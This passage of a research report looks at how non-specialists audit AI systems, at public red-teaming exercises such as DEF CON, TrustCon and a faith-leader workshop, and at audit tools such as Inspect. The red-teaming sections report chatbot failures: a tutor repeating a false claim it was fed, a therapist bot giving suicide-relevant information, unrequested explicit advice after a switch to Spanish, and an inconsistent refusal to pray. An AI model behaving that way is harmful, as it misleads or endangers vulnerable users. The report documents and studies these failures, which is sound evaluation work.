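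The project designed the workbench with partners and other people from health and cultural heritage, but the launch announcement includes no results from anyone using the finished version. Responsible AI UK's page lists a rigorous evaluation before user training, and the project runs until March 2028. The workshops give good reason to think that people need help with measures, but there is no published evidence yet that this tool leads them to better ones.

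### WeAudit, IndieLabel and the people who receive the findings

WeAudit (2025) covers systems that generate images from written descriptions. Its designers wanted to connect users who notice harms with the company practitioners who would have to act on them, because earlier research had mostly studied the two groups separately.

A user starts by entering two terms, such as "a tenant" and "a landlord", and comparing the two sets of images side by side. This gives her a second case to judge the first against, which beginners often leave out. If the difference troubles her, the tool helps her write a report on what she saw and why it may be harmful. Other users can discuss what she found and add to it. The end product is a report for practitioners, as Rezk and colleagues note in their summary of the project.

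The designers tested WeAudit with users over three weeks and interviewed practitioners who work on generative AI in industry. They found that the tool helped users notice and think about possible harms, and describe them in ways practitioners could act on. This evidence goes further than what has been published for PHAWM's workbench because it includes the views of people who would receive the reports. But practitioners may call a report useful in an interview without changing a model because of it. A few pictures from each prompt can also suggest a pattern without establishing how common it is.

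Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built IndieLabel, an older tool that reduces the labour of testing at scale. It helps people form a hypothesis, find evidence for it and communicate the result. The software under audit was Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. A thorough audit would normally require someone to label thousands of comments. With IndieLabel, a user labels a small number, and the tool predicts how she would label the rest, using other people's labels. It then shows her where her opinion and the software's score differ, and she investigates those comments and writes a report.

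Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel. According to Stanford's account of the project, they found problems in Perspective API that experts had already identified, as well as new ones. Rediscovering known problems shows that the method can find real faults. Its weakness is that most of the labels are predictions. If IndieLabel predicts a user's opinions wrongly and she doesn't read the comments herself, she may blame Perspective API for a disagreement that doesn't exist.

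*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gave four practitioners from the e-commerce industry the records of audits that people had carried out with an AI assistant, and asked what they would need to know to interpret, verify and act on the findings. The study separates what a record tells practitioners from what else they need before acting. If the housing charity reported that a chatbot gave a tenant bad advice, for example, a developer might understand the problem but be unable to reproduce the answer without the exact wording and the date. Four people from one industry are too few to show which details matter most in general.

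### Local knowledge and technical knowledge

Participants in two further studies had substantial knowledge, but of different subjects. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of O‘ahu. Schools in Hawai‘i must include Hawaiian language and culture in their teaching, and many teachers now use generative AI to prepare lessons.

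In an example from Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT answered a question about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawai‘i by saying that people welcomed him at first, that tensions grew and that his visit ended with his death in 1779. It did not mention that he had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief, or that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. An evaluator who checked each sentence for accuracy might find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, she would need to know what the answer left out and have a measure that counts omissions.

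The educators proposed tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it reflected Western accounts or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problematic content. Some general auditing tools have similar features, but the educators had more specific needs. For example, a list of web pages would not be enough, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice and they wanted to trace the lineage of the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should audit together, rather than leaving the work to isolated individuals, and should have a say in who audits and for what purpose.

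These were designs for tools, and the workshops did not test whether using them would help teachers find more errors. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the harms and designs may not apply elsewhere. The study does show that a measure can require local knowledge. A statistician who could tell the teachers how many answers to sample would still need them to explain what a good answer about Cook contains.

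The participants in the other study, *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), knew more about the technology. The researchers held a 90-minute session for 16 queer people at a workshop of the EurIPS conference in 2025. The participants worked in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy, but had no formal training in auditing, so they were non-specialists by the definition used here.

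The organisers divided them into four groups and gave each a scenario: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that shows personal advertisements, a system that removes sexual images from social media, or the work of people who label hateful content to train such systems. Each group also received a worksheet that sorted harms into four kinds: content (what a system produces or promotes), conduct (the behaviour it makes possible), contact (the relationships it creates or cuts off) and contract (the terms people have to accept). The groups had 30 minutes to place harms in these categories at each stage of a system's development, then ten minutes to pick out their main findings.

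All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group with the mental health chatbot, for example, worried about training it on therapists' transcripts, because clinical writing has a history of treating queer identities as illnesses. The group also thought the benefit of access to the chatbot might outweigh its harms for a young person in a hostile home with no sympathetic therapist nearby. The Glasgow participants had asked for a way to record this kind of impact.

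The scenarios described types of system, so nobody tested a real product. Participants practised noticing and stating harms, but not sampling, running tests or interpreting results. Technical knowledge would probably have helped most with the last three. The two studies also cannot show whether local or technical knowledge makes a better auditor, because the educators designed tools while the conference participants classified harms, and no one scored either group's work against a common standard.

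### Whether guidance steers the findings

The designers of a guided tool, such as a worksheet, choose its questions in advance, so the tool may lead people to the harms the designers expected. The designers may then take this agreement as confirmation. This would undermine much of the reason for involving non-specialists, who are supposed to identify harms that specialists have missed.

*Queering the Audits* gives some grounds for the worry. The worksheet's guiding questions included who had decided that the problem needed solving and whose data the developers had included, so it is not surprising that every group found harms in problem definition and data collection. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheet may have contributed to this agreement. They did not run a conventional audit of the same systems for comparison, so they do not claim to have shown that community auditors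 find harms that technical audits miss. In Geneva, several of the solutions that the panel accepted, including notices about data handling and stronger external audits, were ones that a round table of lawyers would be expected to propose.

People who lack experience often want direction, and the SPARRA participants said that a ready-made list of harms would help them. Yet participants in the CHI 2026 study named impacts that no current list contained. The researchers did not compare results with and without a list, so it is unclear whether participants given one would have named the same impacts or stopped at a listed one that seemed close enough.

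Working without guidance has drawbacks too. Eticas Foundation, which works with communities on audits, objects that user-led methods put the burden on individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. Unguided people are also influenced by one another and by news stories. A charity that gets no help may document many real harms but be unable to persuade others that they are common.

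Changing the order of the steps could reduce the conflict. A tool can ask users to write down harms on a blank page before showing them a list, and record whether each harm came from the user or the list. The Geneva project did something similar, collecting people's own suggestions before the panel considered the 26 candidates. An experiment comparing the two orders would also be fairly cheap to run. Half the groups would see the list at the start and half only after writing their own, and the researchers would count how many harms each half named that were not on the list.

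Steering is harder to notice in a tool's default measures than in its list of harms. A tenant can see that the list leaves out her worry, but she is less likely to see that a default measure, such as a count of legal errors, leaves it out. If a tool offers examples of measures, as the Glasgow participants asked, it should show for each measure at least one case where it leads to the wrong verdict.

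### How much of this concerns frontier models

Very little of this evidence comes from audits of frontier models. SPARRA produces a risk score, SAM classifies children's speech, Perspective API scores comments and WeAudit covers images. The search-engine study used models that were several years old. The educators in Hawai‘i discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT but did not test one in a structured way. The conference participants worked from imagined systems.

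The skills of noticing and stating a harm should carry over fairly well to frontier models, since they depend mainly on knowing the setting. Choosing a measure is likely to be harder. A risk score such as SPARRA can be compared with what later happens to the patient, but somebody has to read and judge a chatbot's answer about eviction. Sampling is harder still. SPARRA covers a known set of patients, but there is no register of all the questions people ask a frontier model, and these may range from tenancies to tax returns.

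An organisation can make an audit manageable by limiting it to one product, one group of users and one kind of question, as the housing charity does. A guided tool that works for such an audit may still not help anyone judge the underlying model across all its uses. Specialists have not settled how to make that broader judgement, and a longer worksheet will not solve the problem.

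## Public red-teaming exercises

In a public red-teaming exercise, an organiser gathers people in person or online, gives them a model and asks them to make it misbehave. The model is usually general-purpose, so these exercises are more directly relevant to frontier models than audits of risk scores and search engines are.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. They describe four steps that most exercises share:

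1. An organiser brings together people who think critically.
2. The organiser gives them access to the system.
3. They try to draw out undesirable behaviour.
4. Somebody analyses the results, to correct the faults and test later models.

The first three steps can lower all four kinds of barrier for a day. Suppose a caseworker from the housing charity attends an exercise on advice chatbots. The event removes two material barriers by giving her a working account and permission to type things that the terms of service might otherwise forbid. A set task and written instructions make up for some of the skills she lacks. She also has an occasion to test and someone to give her results to, and other participants may persuade her that the work is worth doing. The next day, she is back to her own account and its ordinary terms, her manager still has no hours to spare, and the fourth step depends on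 other people.

### DEF CON and other exercises

The first large public red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI hosted it with partners from industry, government and civil society. Developers had agreed not to ban participants' accounts. Participants tested models from eight major developers for 21 kinds of weakness, including factual errors, bias and misdirection. The organisers scored participants as in a capture-the-flag contest, a security competition in which people solve challenges.

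Community college students also took part. One expert who wanted them at such events told Singh and colleagues that every American community college has its own local industries and problems. In one area, for example, loggers also work metal and the coast is eroding. The students can therefore try uses of a model that its developer would never think of.

The organisers published a transparency report and an open dataset of conversations in which participants got the models to produce harmful content. The dataset became the basis of a bounty programme in 2024. It cannot show how often the models produce such content in ordinary use.

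A contest also suits people who already know how to make models fail. According to Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), published two months after the event, red teaming still favoured people with advanced technical skills, although DEF CON had experimented with requiring less expertise.

Other exercises differ from DEF CON mainly in whom they invite and who decides which harms to look for.

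| Exercise | Who took part | Who chose the harms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Nibbler, from July 2023 | Volunteers looking for innocent requests that produce harmful images | Participants found and labelled them, within set categories |
| DEF CON, August 2023 | Conference visitors and community college students | The organisers |
| AI Democracy Projects | Election officials, with experts from research, journalism and civil society | The organisers, who asked about bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness |
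| Greenwood, Tulsa | People invited by SeedAI and Black Tech Street | The organisers, who mixed tests with practical tasks such as planning a business launch |
| TrustCon 2025 | Online-safety professionals, advocates, academics and regulators | The organisers chose two kinds of chatbot, and participants invented scenarios |
| Faith leaders, published in 2026 | Eleven Jewish, Christian and Muslim leaders | Participants chose the scenarios, and researchers turned some concerns into measures |

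In *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*, Weedon, Skeadas and Amos (2025) describe a workshop they ran at TrustCon, a conference for people who work on online safety. Participants tested a virtual therapist and a history tutor called "Ask the Historian". The tutor accepted a participant's false claim that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders and repeated it in later answers. The therapist gave a participant who was playing a depressed patient information that could have helped with suicide. When participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had previously kept to proper limits gave unrequested, explicit advice on infidelity. The organisers don't report how many attempts participants made, so it is unclear how hard these failures were to find.

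### Eleven faith leaders and ChatGPT

The exercise with the most detailed results took place at Microsoft Research, where Lutz and Weyl (2026, *Red teaming with faith leaders*) invited 11 faith leaders from the Seattle area for a day. They chose faith leaders because many people in a crisis turn to a priest, rabbi or imam rather than a psychologist, and some now put the same questions to a chatbot. All the participants had used ChatGPT or something similar, and two had once worked in technology, though not on language models.

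The day began with a short lecture on how language models work and how companies test them. Participants then discussed their hopes and fears and wrote scenarios, and they could name uses where a chatbot should not be involved at all. They practised alone before forming three mixed-faith teams, and recorded every prompt, answer and reaction in a spreadsheet. They tried 738 prompts on GPT-5, about 67 per person, covering 126 scenarios.

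The researchers had proposed dividing users into benign and malicious. The faith leaders objected that people's intentions are often mixed, and that sincere people can also come to harm. For example, someone who believes the world is about to end may act on that belief and ruin himself.

Participants thought ChatGPT did better than expected, but they drew on their own experience to find faults. It offered to pray for a priest but refused to pray for a rabbi on the same team. One pair of answers is not enough to tell whether the model treats Jews worse or its answers simply vary, but the refusal could hurt a grieving user either way. Participants also noticed that ChatGPT kept the conversation going and never referred anyone to a local congregation or scholar.

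Lutz then varied the workshop's prompts so that each could be tried for all three religions where that made sense. She ran the resulting 671 prompts on GPT-4o, an older model, because the testing tool could not reach GPT-5. Microsoft's standard scoring software, which checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, gave only 13 per cent of the cases a score above zero. It flagged nothing when a user wanted to run up credit card debt before the rapture, or when users described what could be religious delusions. It also wrongly flagged an answer about a mourning ritual that one participant had called "fairly balanced".

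The researchers turned four of the participants' concerns into new measures. A language model scored the responses, and Lutz checked 120 of the scores. On one measure, 22.7 per cent of responses directed the user to human help. Almost a third of those did not mention faith communities or experts, so fewer than one response in six referred the user to either. Many of the prompts were questions about theology or history that need no referral, so a response without one is not necessarily a failure.

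The study is better evidence for the value of non-specialists than Gaikwad's translation experiment, which found familiar harms in new languages. The faith leaders named kinds of harm that the standard software did not measure. Lutz and Weyl did not ask professional testers or a language model to list religious harms for comparison, so a cheaper method might have found the same ones.

### What participants and developers get out of it

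The main benefit to participants is knowledge. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people who make a model say whatever they like learn first-hand that perhaps they shouldn't trust it. A student at DEF CON reported that many of her peers planned to start generative AI projects back at college, but plans announced after an exciting conference are weak evidence that anyone followed through.

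The same event can be too advanced for a beginner. A participant in Greenwood rated the group's skill at "level zero to level one" and compared the exercise to feeding caviar to a baby. The participant wanted organisers to start with easier material and build up.

Public red-teaming gives developers prompts that make their models fail, and sometimes a wider idea of what counts as harm. Before this can improve a model, staff must find enough similar failures to establish a pattern, because colleagues resist making a policy from one example. If the harm is new, staff also have to define and label it, a process one industry practitioner called "excruciatingly long and drawn-out". They then usually change a filter or the software around the model, because retraining a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars.

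Outsiders rarely learn whether developers act on the results of red teaming. An auditing expert who joined one exercise heard that the developer might use the prompts to update its safety filters, but never found out whether it did. Singh and colleagues found that organisations seldom told even the consultants they hired what they had done about the faults. Volunteers at public events have less claim to an answer than paid consultants. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that developers nevertheless present red teaming as proof of their public responsibility, though the public knows very little about how they conduct it.

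The two recent exercises give little evidence about whether developers change their products in response to public red-teaming. Weedon and colleagues do not identify any fault that a developer corrected after TrustCon. Lutz and Weyl report no change to the OpenAI product that the faith leaders tested, although Microsoft plans to keep using what it learns from religious communities in its own products.

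A red-teaming exercise that finds no problems proves less than one whose findings go unanswered. One practitioner compared red teaming to a rapid Covid test, in which a positive result probably means you have the disease but a negative one leaves you unsure.

### Who was still absent

Inviting the public does not by itself bring in the people most affected. A Black student at DEF CON told Singh and colleagues that many people in the student's community had never heard of the event. Weedon and colleagues list professionals, advocates and academics among their participants, but no pupils or therapy patients, so the professionals had to imagine those groups' conversations. Eight of the 11 faith leaders were men, everyone tested in English, and no one represented people who refuse to use chatbots.

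Professional testing has similar gaps. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of test prompts. The practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook context, type of interaction and who the user was. According to earlier research reviewed in the paper, affected communities are often missing from red teaming or included only as a token.

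### From supplier of data to judge of harm

Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is something to protect or a resource to use. Developers and organisers give people at least four roles, and an exercise that offers one role may not offer the others.

The humblest role for participants is supplying data. At DEF CON and in Adversarial Nibbler, they produced examples of failures that developers could use to adjust their models. A community college student whom the report calls Zuri was torn about this. She valued the chance to make AI development fairer, but suspected that companies were harvesting data worth more to them than the feedback while looking generous for asking.

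A second role is that of careful user, the "last line of defense" when a model misbehaves. The DEF CON and Greenwood exercises both prepared people for this role. A tenant who has learned to distrust a chatbot is less likely to move out on its advice, but the chatbot will still give other tenants the same advice.

The public can also judge what counts as harm. The DEF CON organisers had mostly decided this when they chose the 21 weaknesses. The faith leaders had much more freedom, though researchers wrote the final measures, and Lutz and Weyl accept that the participants therefore did not own the whole process. Judging harm does not guarantee influence. In 2022 Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models and let them decide which answers were harmful, but labelling an answer gives a person no say over what the company does next. At TrustCon, some of the harms that participants found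 did not match any risk a company would want to reduce.

The last role is overseer, someone the developer must explain its decisions to. None of the exercises in the table seems to have given participants a right to a reply. DEF CON's open dataset allows some oversight, because outsiders can examine it without asking a developer. Without some power of this kind, an exercise can easily become participation washing.

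One organiser thought that the public "just want to be protected" and don't want to discuss design details. This is probably true of most people about most products, but someone still has to decide what to protect them from. The faith leaders' view of this was very different from the one built into Microsoft's scoring software.

### Taking part before a system exists

Singh and colleagues regard tests of finished systems as a sign of unequal power, because people can object to what a model does but cannot shape what the developer builds. Such tests also reduce complicated concerns to labelled examples, much as the report button does on social media. They want the public involved earlier, so that everyday experience of harm informs development from the start. One of the two organisations behind their study, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, runs a database that was a partner in the DEF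 CON event, so this criticism comes partly from people close to the organisers.

If the website's operators had consulted tenants before building the housing chatbot, the tenants could have asked for every question about eviction to go to a human adviser. After the launch, tenants can only report wrong answers one at a time.

Many practitioners prefer to red-team late, when they know what the product is for. Developers of general-purpose models often know little about how people will use them, so it is hard to say in advance what would count as a harm. It is therefore easier to involve people early in red-teaming a particular product, such as a website's chatbot, than the frontier model behind it.

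Some rules do not depend on the product, however. The faith leaders accepted that a chatbot might write a prayer but objected to it claiming to pray with the user. They could have told a developer this before it trained a model.

### Disturbing material, unpaid time and published conversations

Red-teamers may spend hours imagining abuse, suicide or violence and reading what a model writes about it. The experience that makes someone a good tester can also make the work painful. One of the faith leaders belonged to a congregation that had suffered a shooting, and participants drew on such events to work out how an attacker might use AI.

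Lutz and Weyl reminded participants throughout the day that they could stop, and scheduled several breaks. They set no quota of prompts, and participants could choose their subjects and work alone if they wished. They made no audio recording and attributed no quotations. They suggest that scenarios with mixed motives were easier on participants, who did not have to spend the day pretending to be purely malicious. This is plausible, but they did not measure distress, and faith leaders are used to dealing with other people's crises. A tenant who has recently lost her home might need to know the subjects in advance and have someone to talk to afterwards.

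Competitions discourage participants from using some of these safeguards. If each success earns points, a participant who takes a break or avoids an upsetting subject falls behind. An organiser could limit this by offering several subjects worth equal points.

Lutz and Weyl gave participants meals but no money, partly because many faith leaders cannot accept payment. A tenant who would lose a day's wages could not join without pay. The Glasgow auditing workshops paid £40 a session. Participants also need to know beforehand whether the organisers will publish their conversations. An open dataset like DEF CON's is useful to researchers, but a caseworker who typed in a client's real story could not withdraw it after publication.

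### Guides for people who want to start

Written instructions could help people who never attend an event. Lutz and Weyl's study provides one of the fuller sets, with a plan for the day, definitions of the four measures, a sample marking guide and a free testing tool called PyRIT. They say that their method requires no technical expertise and that the computer tests cost less than $30. The first claim is fair for the workshop, which another congregation could copy after reading the paper. For the computer tests, however, a researcher had to write the variations, run the software and check the marks, and the $30 does not cover that labour.

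Singh and colleagues include an appendix on design choices, which is more useful for planning an exercise than for attending one. The TrustCon organisers gave participants instructions and sample prompts, and taught them to present findings to product teams, lawyers and executives. Their article includes lessons from the exercise but not the instructions. The most practical lesson for the housing charity is to test in every language its clients use, because a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Spanish.

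None of the three publications compares beginners who had a guide with beginners who did not. A detailed guide also has a drawback, since red teams are supposed to question routine. Singh and colleagues found that testers who know too little about a system have trouble knowing where to begin, while those who know it too well keep looking for familiar failures. A guide for newcomers could address both problems by setting firm rules for records and safety but leaving the subject matter open. The caseworker would be instructed to save the exact question, answer and date, leave out clients' details and stop when she has had enough, but she would decide what to ask.

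## Usage barriers in audit and evaluation tools

Usage barriers can lead a caseworker to reject all the available software for testing a chatbot, even though she is willing, has an account and enough time, and could design and mark the test herself. People like her don't use these tools because they help with a different stage of the work, are designed for different users, or produce results that nobody has to act on.

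### Seven stages of an audit

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied which tools auditors have and which they need. They interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools, at 24 organisations including technology companies, universities, government agencies and newsrooms. They also collected 390 tools, including software, checklists, databases and statements of principle, and sorted them into seven stages of an audit. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop talk that also draws on 35 interviews, reports over 400 tools.

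| Stage | Tools | What the housing charity would do at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Find out which chatbots tenants use and what goes wrong |
| Standards identification and management | 184 | Decide what counts as an acceptable answer |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Get access or records through a channel the website provides |
| Data collection | 42 | Gather answers without the website's help |
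| Performance analysis | 116 | Work out the rate of dangerous answers |
| Audit communication | 2 | Explain the result to tenants, journalists and officials |
| Advocacy | 13 | Press the website or a regulator for a change |

Ojewale and colleagues treat standards and performance analysis as the evaluation part of an audit. These two stages have 300 entries, while harms discovery, communication and advocacy have 58. (The entries add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.) Of the 184 standards tools, 75 are statements of principle and similar documents, which few people would call tools. Excluding them lowers the ratio from about five to one to nearly four to one.

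The number of tools is only a rough guide to need, because some tasks don't require software and some obstacles can't be removed by it. A charity that has tested a chatbot can explain its result to a journalist by telephone, and no software will make a regulator open an investigation. The auditors named lack of funding as a particular obstacle to getting results acted on. Some of the missing tools would still help. Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports, for example, so a charity in one city cannot easily learn that another has already tested the same chatbot.

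Many of the auditors dealt with the gaps by adapting existing tools or building their own. A journalist wrote custom programs to collect data from websites, but the programs constantly broke. A government auditor said that 90 per cent of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and the survey found no tool made for that job. One auditor inside a company built a system from scratch for another reason. Colleagues could not take their algorithm elsewhere for a more favourable evaluation, so the auditor's findings had more influence.

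A charity without a programmer cannot adapt audit tools to its needs. It may also have trouble choosing one, since even professional auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they were unsure which tool suited which problem. One auditor suggested putting expiry dates on tools, because an outdated tool can give wrong results without warning.

The evidence is getting old. Ojewale and colleagues collected tools from August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to September 2023. They searched in English and found mostly Western tools. Many of the tools were made for systems that sort or score people, and the collection lacks newer software for testing chatbots.

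### Whom the tools are for

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed part of the pattern. It reviewed 226 tools for building or governing AI responsibly and recorded whom each one addressed. Only 82 came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, even with hypothetical case studies counted as evidence. Of those 82, 78 per cent addressed developers, 11 per cent (nine tools) addressed end users, and 9.8 per cent (eight tools) addressed the communities that a system affects.

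Some of these few tools would not help a charity run a test. Kuehnert and colleagues include model cards among the tools for affected communities. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, which a tenant can read but can't use to test anything. Most of the tools for affected communities are also used after release. One detects whether a developer has already trained a model on a particular person's writing, when it is too late for that person to refuse. Microsoft's Community Jury was the only tool with any validation that involved these communities in the first stage, when an organisation decides whether an AI system is worth having.

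In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong and colleagues studied the documentation of 27 AI ethics toolkits to see what kind of user it was written for. As Ojewale and colleagues summarise it, the toolkits present ethics as mainly technical work for individual practitioners and fail to address unequal power or institutional obstacles. The intended user seems to be an engineer who works for the developer and can already access and change the model and its data. Such a user needs help calculating a fairness score but not getting answers from the developer.

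Catalogues of tools can make these barriers worse. A charity might reasonably start with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. According to the catalogue, most of its technical tools are open-source projects in the top 1 per cent for popularity with programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, measured by how many people have copied or bookmarked them. ChatGPT fills in some of the catalogue's fields, including each tool's target users, before a review.

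Meerkat, a finalist in a Stanford competition for audit tools, tries to let auditors include end users and experts in other subjects. Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge Finalists* explains that auditors struggle to do this because existing tools lack a no-code interface. Meerkat is itself a Python library, so somebody who can program still has to set it up for everyone else. The PHAWM workbench and WeAudit are aimed more directly at people who can't program.

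A tool that anyone can use may still have no effect. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that most evaluations of such tools test whether people can use them, but not whether using them changes how anyone develops AI. Watching a volunteer complete a worksheet is much easier than tracking what a company does with her findings over a year.

### Sixty questions in Inspect

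Inspect shows what a well-equipped professional tool asks of a small organisation. It is a free, open-source framework for evaluating language models, which the UK government's AI Security Institute released in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. To put its sixty questions about tenancies through Inspect, the housing charity would have to do the following:

1. Install Python on a computer, then install Inspect and the software package of the company whose model it wants to test.
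2. Open a developer account with that company and create an API key, a long password that lets software use the account. Anyone who gets hold of the key can spend the charity's money, so it should also set a spending limit.
3. Save the questions as a dataset. A spreadsheet will do, with the tenant's question in one column and the lawyer's correct answer in another.
4. Write a short Python file that defines the task. It names the dataset, a solver, which controls how Inspect puts each question to the model, and a scorer, which marks the answers. The simplest solver just sends the question.
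5. Type a command that names the model and says how many times to repeat each question.
6. Open the log, in which Inspect has saved every question, answer and mark, and read enough of it to judge whether the marks are right.

A programmer might finish these steps in an afternoon once the questions are written. The scorer needs the most thought, because Inspect's simpler scorers look for particular words in the answer. If the charity set one to look for "court order", it would pass the answer "Your landlord does not need a court order", which is the mistake the charity is worried about.

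The charity could use a second language model as the scorer and give it the lawyer's answer as a guide. Suppose this model flags 90 per cent of dangerous answers and 5 per cent of safe ones. If 27 of 300 answers are dangerous, it will flag about 24 of them and about 14 safe answers. The measured failure rate will be nearly 13 per cent, when the true rate is 9 per cent, and more than a third of the flagged answers will be safe. Caseworkers can correct this by reading all the flagged answers and a random sample of the others, but this reduces the work the software saves them.

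Not knowing Python is a skills barrier for someone who wants to run many evaluations. The caseworker can write realistic questions and recognise a dangerous answer, which are the skills her test depends on. She needs code only because the tool requires it, just as a reporting form may have a compulsory field that a caseworker cannot fill in and should not have to.

Even with a programmer, the charity would still have its main problem. Inspect connects easily to models that have an API, but the charity wants to test a property website's chatbot, which may not have one. Testing the underlying model instead would leave out the website's instructions and filters.

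Volunteers would probably do better with a spreadsheet than with Inspect for this audit. Inspect is worthwhile when an organisation wants to repeat a test after every update or compare several models. It also suits a charity or small firm building its own chatbot, because the builder knows the chatbot's instructions and can include them in the test.

### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 to help companies show that their AI systems meet principles such as fairness and transparency. The company runs software tests and supplies evidence for a checklist of processes, and AI Verify puts the results in a report. The original software could test models that classify or predict from tabular data or images, but not chatbots. The user also needs the model and suitable test data, so a person refused a loan could not use it to test the bank's lending model.

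Project Moonshot, which the AI Verify Foundation released in 2024, is closer to what the housing charity needs. It tests language models and products built on them. Users can choose ready-made tests or type their own attacks in a web interface, and send the same prompt to several models at once. They still have to install the software and connect it to a model through an API.

| Method | Work it removes | Judgement it still demands |
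|---|---|---|
| Typing questions by hand | None, but it needs no installation or API | How to ask every question in the same way |
| Inspect | Sending questions, repeating them, saving answers and calculating scores | Whether the scorer's marks are right |
| AI Verify in its original form | Choosing fairness measures from scratch and laying out a report | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims |
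| Project Moonshot | Writing code for common tests | Whether a ready-made test has anything to do with the harm in question |

Users can easily skip judging whether a test suits the system's purpose. A caseworker checking a chatbot that advises tenants may run ready-made tests for toxic language and bias because they are on the menu. The chatbot could pass them all and still wrongly tell tenants that a landlord may change the locks. Writing her own test takes longer, but she can base it on what her clients have asked.

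### Published benchmark scores

An organisation can avoid running its own evaluation by looking up a score that somebody else has measured. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to compare models, and developers usually publish several benchmark scores with each frontier model. A charity, for example, might want to know whether a chatbot's high score on legal questions means that the charity can recommend it.

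Even an accurate benchmark score mostly does not show how well a model on a website will answer questions about a particular legal problem, such as eviction. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 legal questions, of which 20 concern eviction. A model that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right scores 98 per cent. The questions may also be based on another country's law, and the score does not cover whatever the website has added to the model. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* argues more broadly that evaluation tools often use one language and strip away context, and so fail to capture how models behave in real use.

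Published scores are still useful for ruling models out. If a model does badly on a general test of Polish, a charity with many Polish clients has good reason to avoid it without running its own test. The charity still has to compare the models that score well, but there may be two of them instead of ten. A small organisation cannot realistically test for a very rare or dangerous capability itself, so it will have to rely on published results and on whoever checked them.

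### Guidance for charities, small firms and public bodies

Written guidance costs less than software and could help an organisation decide whether it needs a test at all, but much of it is too general to do so. One person at a large technology company told Ojewale and colleagues that companies and institutions struggle to work out what they should do, and that a checklist is not the right answer but at least gives them somewhere to start. Others wanted guidance to cover more than fairness, such as privacy or whether a system works.

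The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers safety, security and privacy as well as fairness, but Ojewale and colleagues found its advice on specific evaluation methods fairly broad. A large company can assign staff to turn such a framework into procedures, while a four-person charity that reads "measure the risks" still has to work out the practical steps, such as writing sixty test questions.

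Public bodies have somewhat better tools. Kuehnert and colleagues found only two tools that had been validated at all and covered every stage of an AI system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. These are Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist and the US Government Accountability Office's Accountability Framework, which sets out questions and procedures for auditors. An auditor in a local authority could adapt the framework, particularly if the authority has a contractual right to see the supplier's records. A small firm that subscribes to a chatbot has no such right, so it might be unable to answer many of the framework's questions.

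The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington publishes an Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for community groups. Ojewale and colleagues list it as one of the few tools for finding and working with affected people, so it suits the charity's early discussions with tenants. They found only six tools for setting standards with affected groups, but 41 checklists and other self-assessments, most of them for developers and researchers.

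An interviewee at a large technology company wanted regulators to distinguish between what a company must, should and could do. A guide for charities would also work better in this form than as a long list of good practices. It might put a dated record of each answer, without clients' details, under "must", correct answers prepared in advance under "should", and tests in other languages under "could". A small organisation could then complete only the first part and still have a record worth sending.

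### Developers who ask users for help

Whatever tool or guide the charity uses, its findings have no effect until the company acts on them. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which over 65 per cent said the organisations they audited had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. Some auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had seen an audited organisation block publication or narrow the audit's scope.

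*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of the company's side. It is based on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, who also worked on designs for a better process. All 12 had some experience of involving users in audits, so the study doesn't cover companies that had never tried it.

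The practitioners wanted to know how users experienced harmful behaviour and what their own teams had overlooked. They also wanted evidence to support the case they had to make for fairness work inside the company. But they found it hard to recruit people with relevant experience and to give them a reason to take part. They also struggled to guide users without steering them towards what the team already knew to look for, a problem that designers of auditing worksheets share.

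The practitioners also had trouble turning many users' opinions into a decision. Suppose 50 tenants rate the same answer from the housing chatbot. The five who are reading in a second language all say they cannot follow it, while the other 45 find it clear. A majority vote passes the answer with 90 per cent approval, although it failed everyone in the group the tenants were worried about. The company can notice this only if it knows which tenants were reading in a second language. Collecting such details raises privacy questions, and the practitioners already faced privacy and legal worries, the risk of bad publicity, and a profit motive that worked against protecting marginalised groups.

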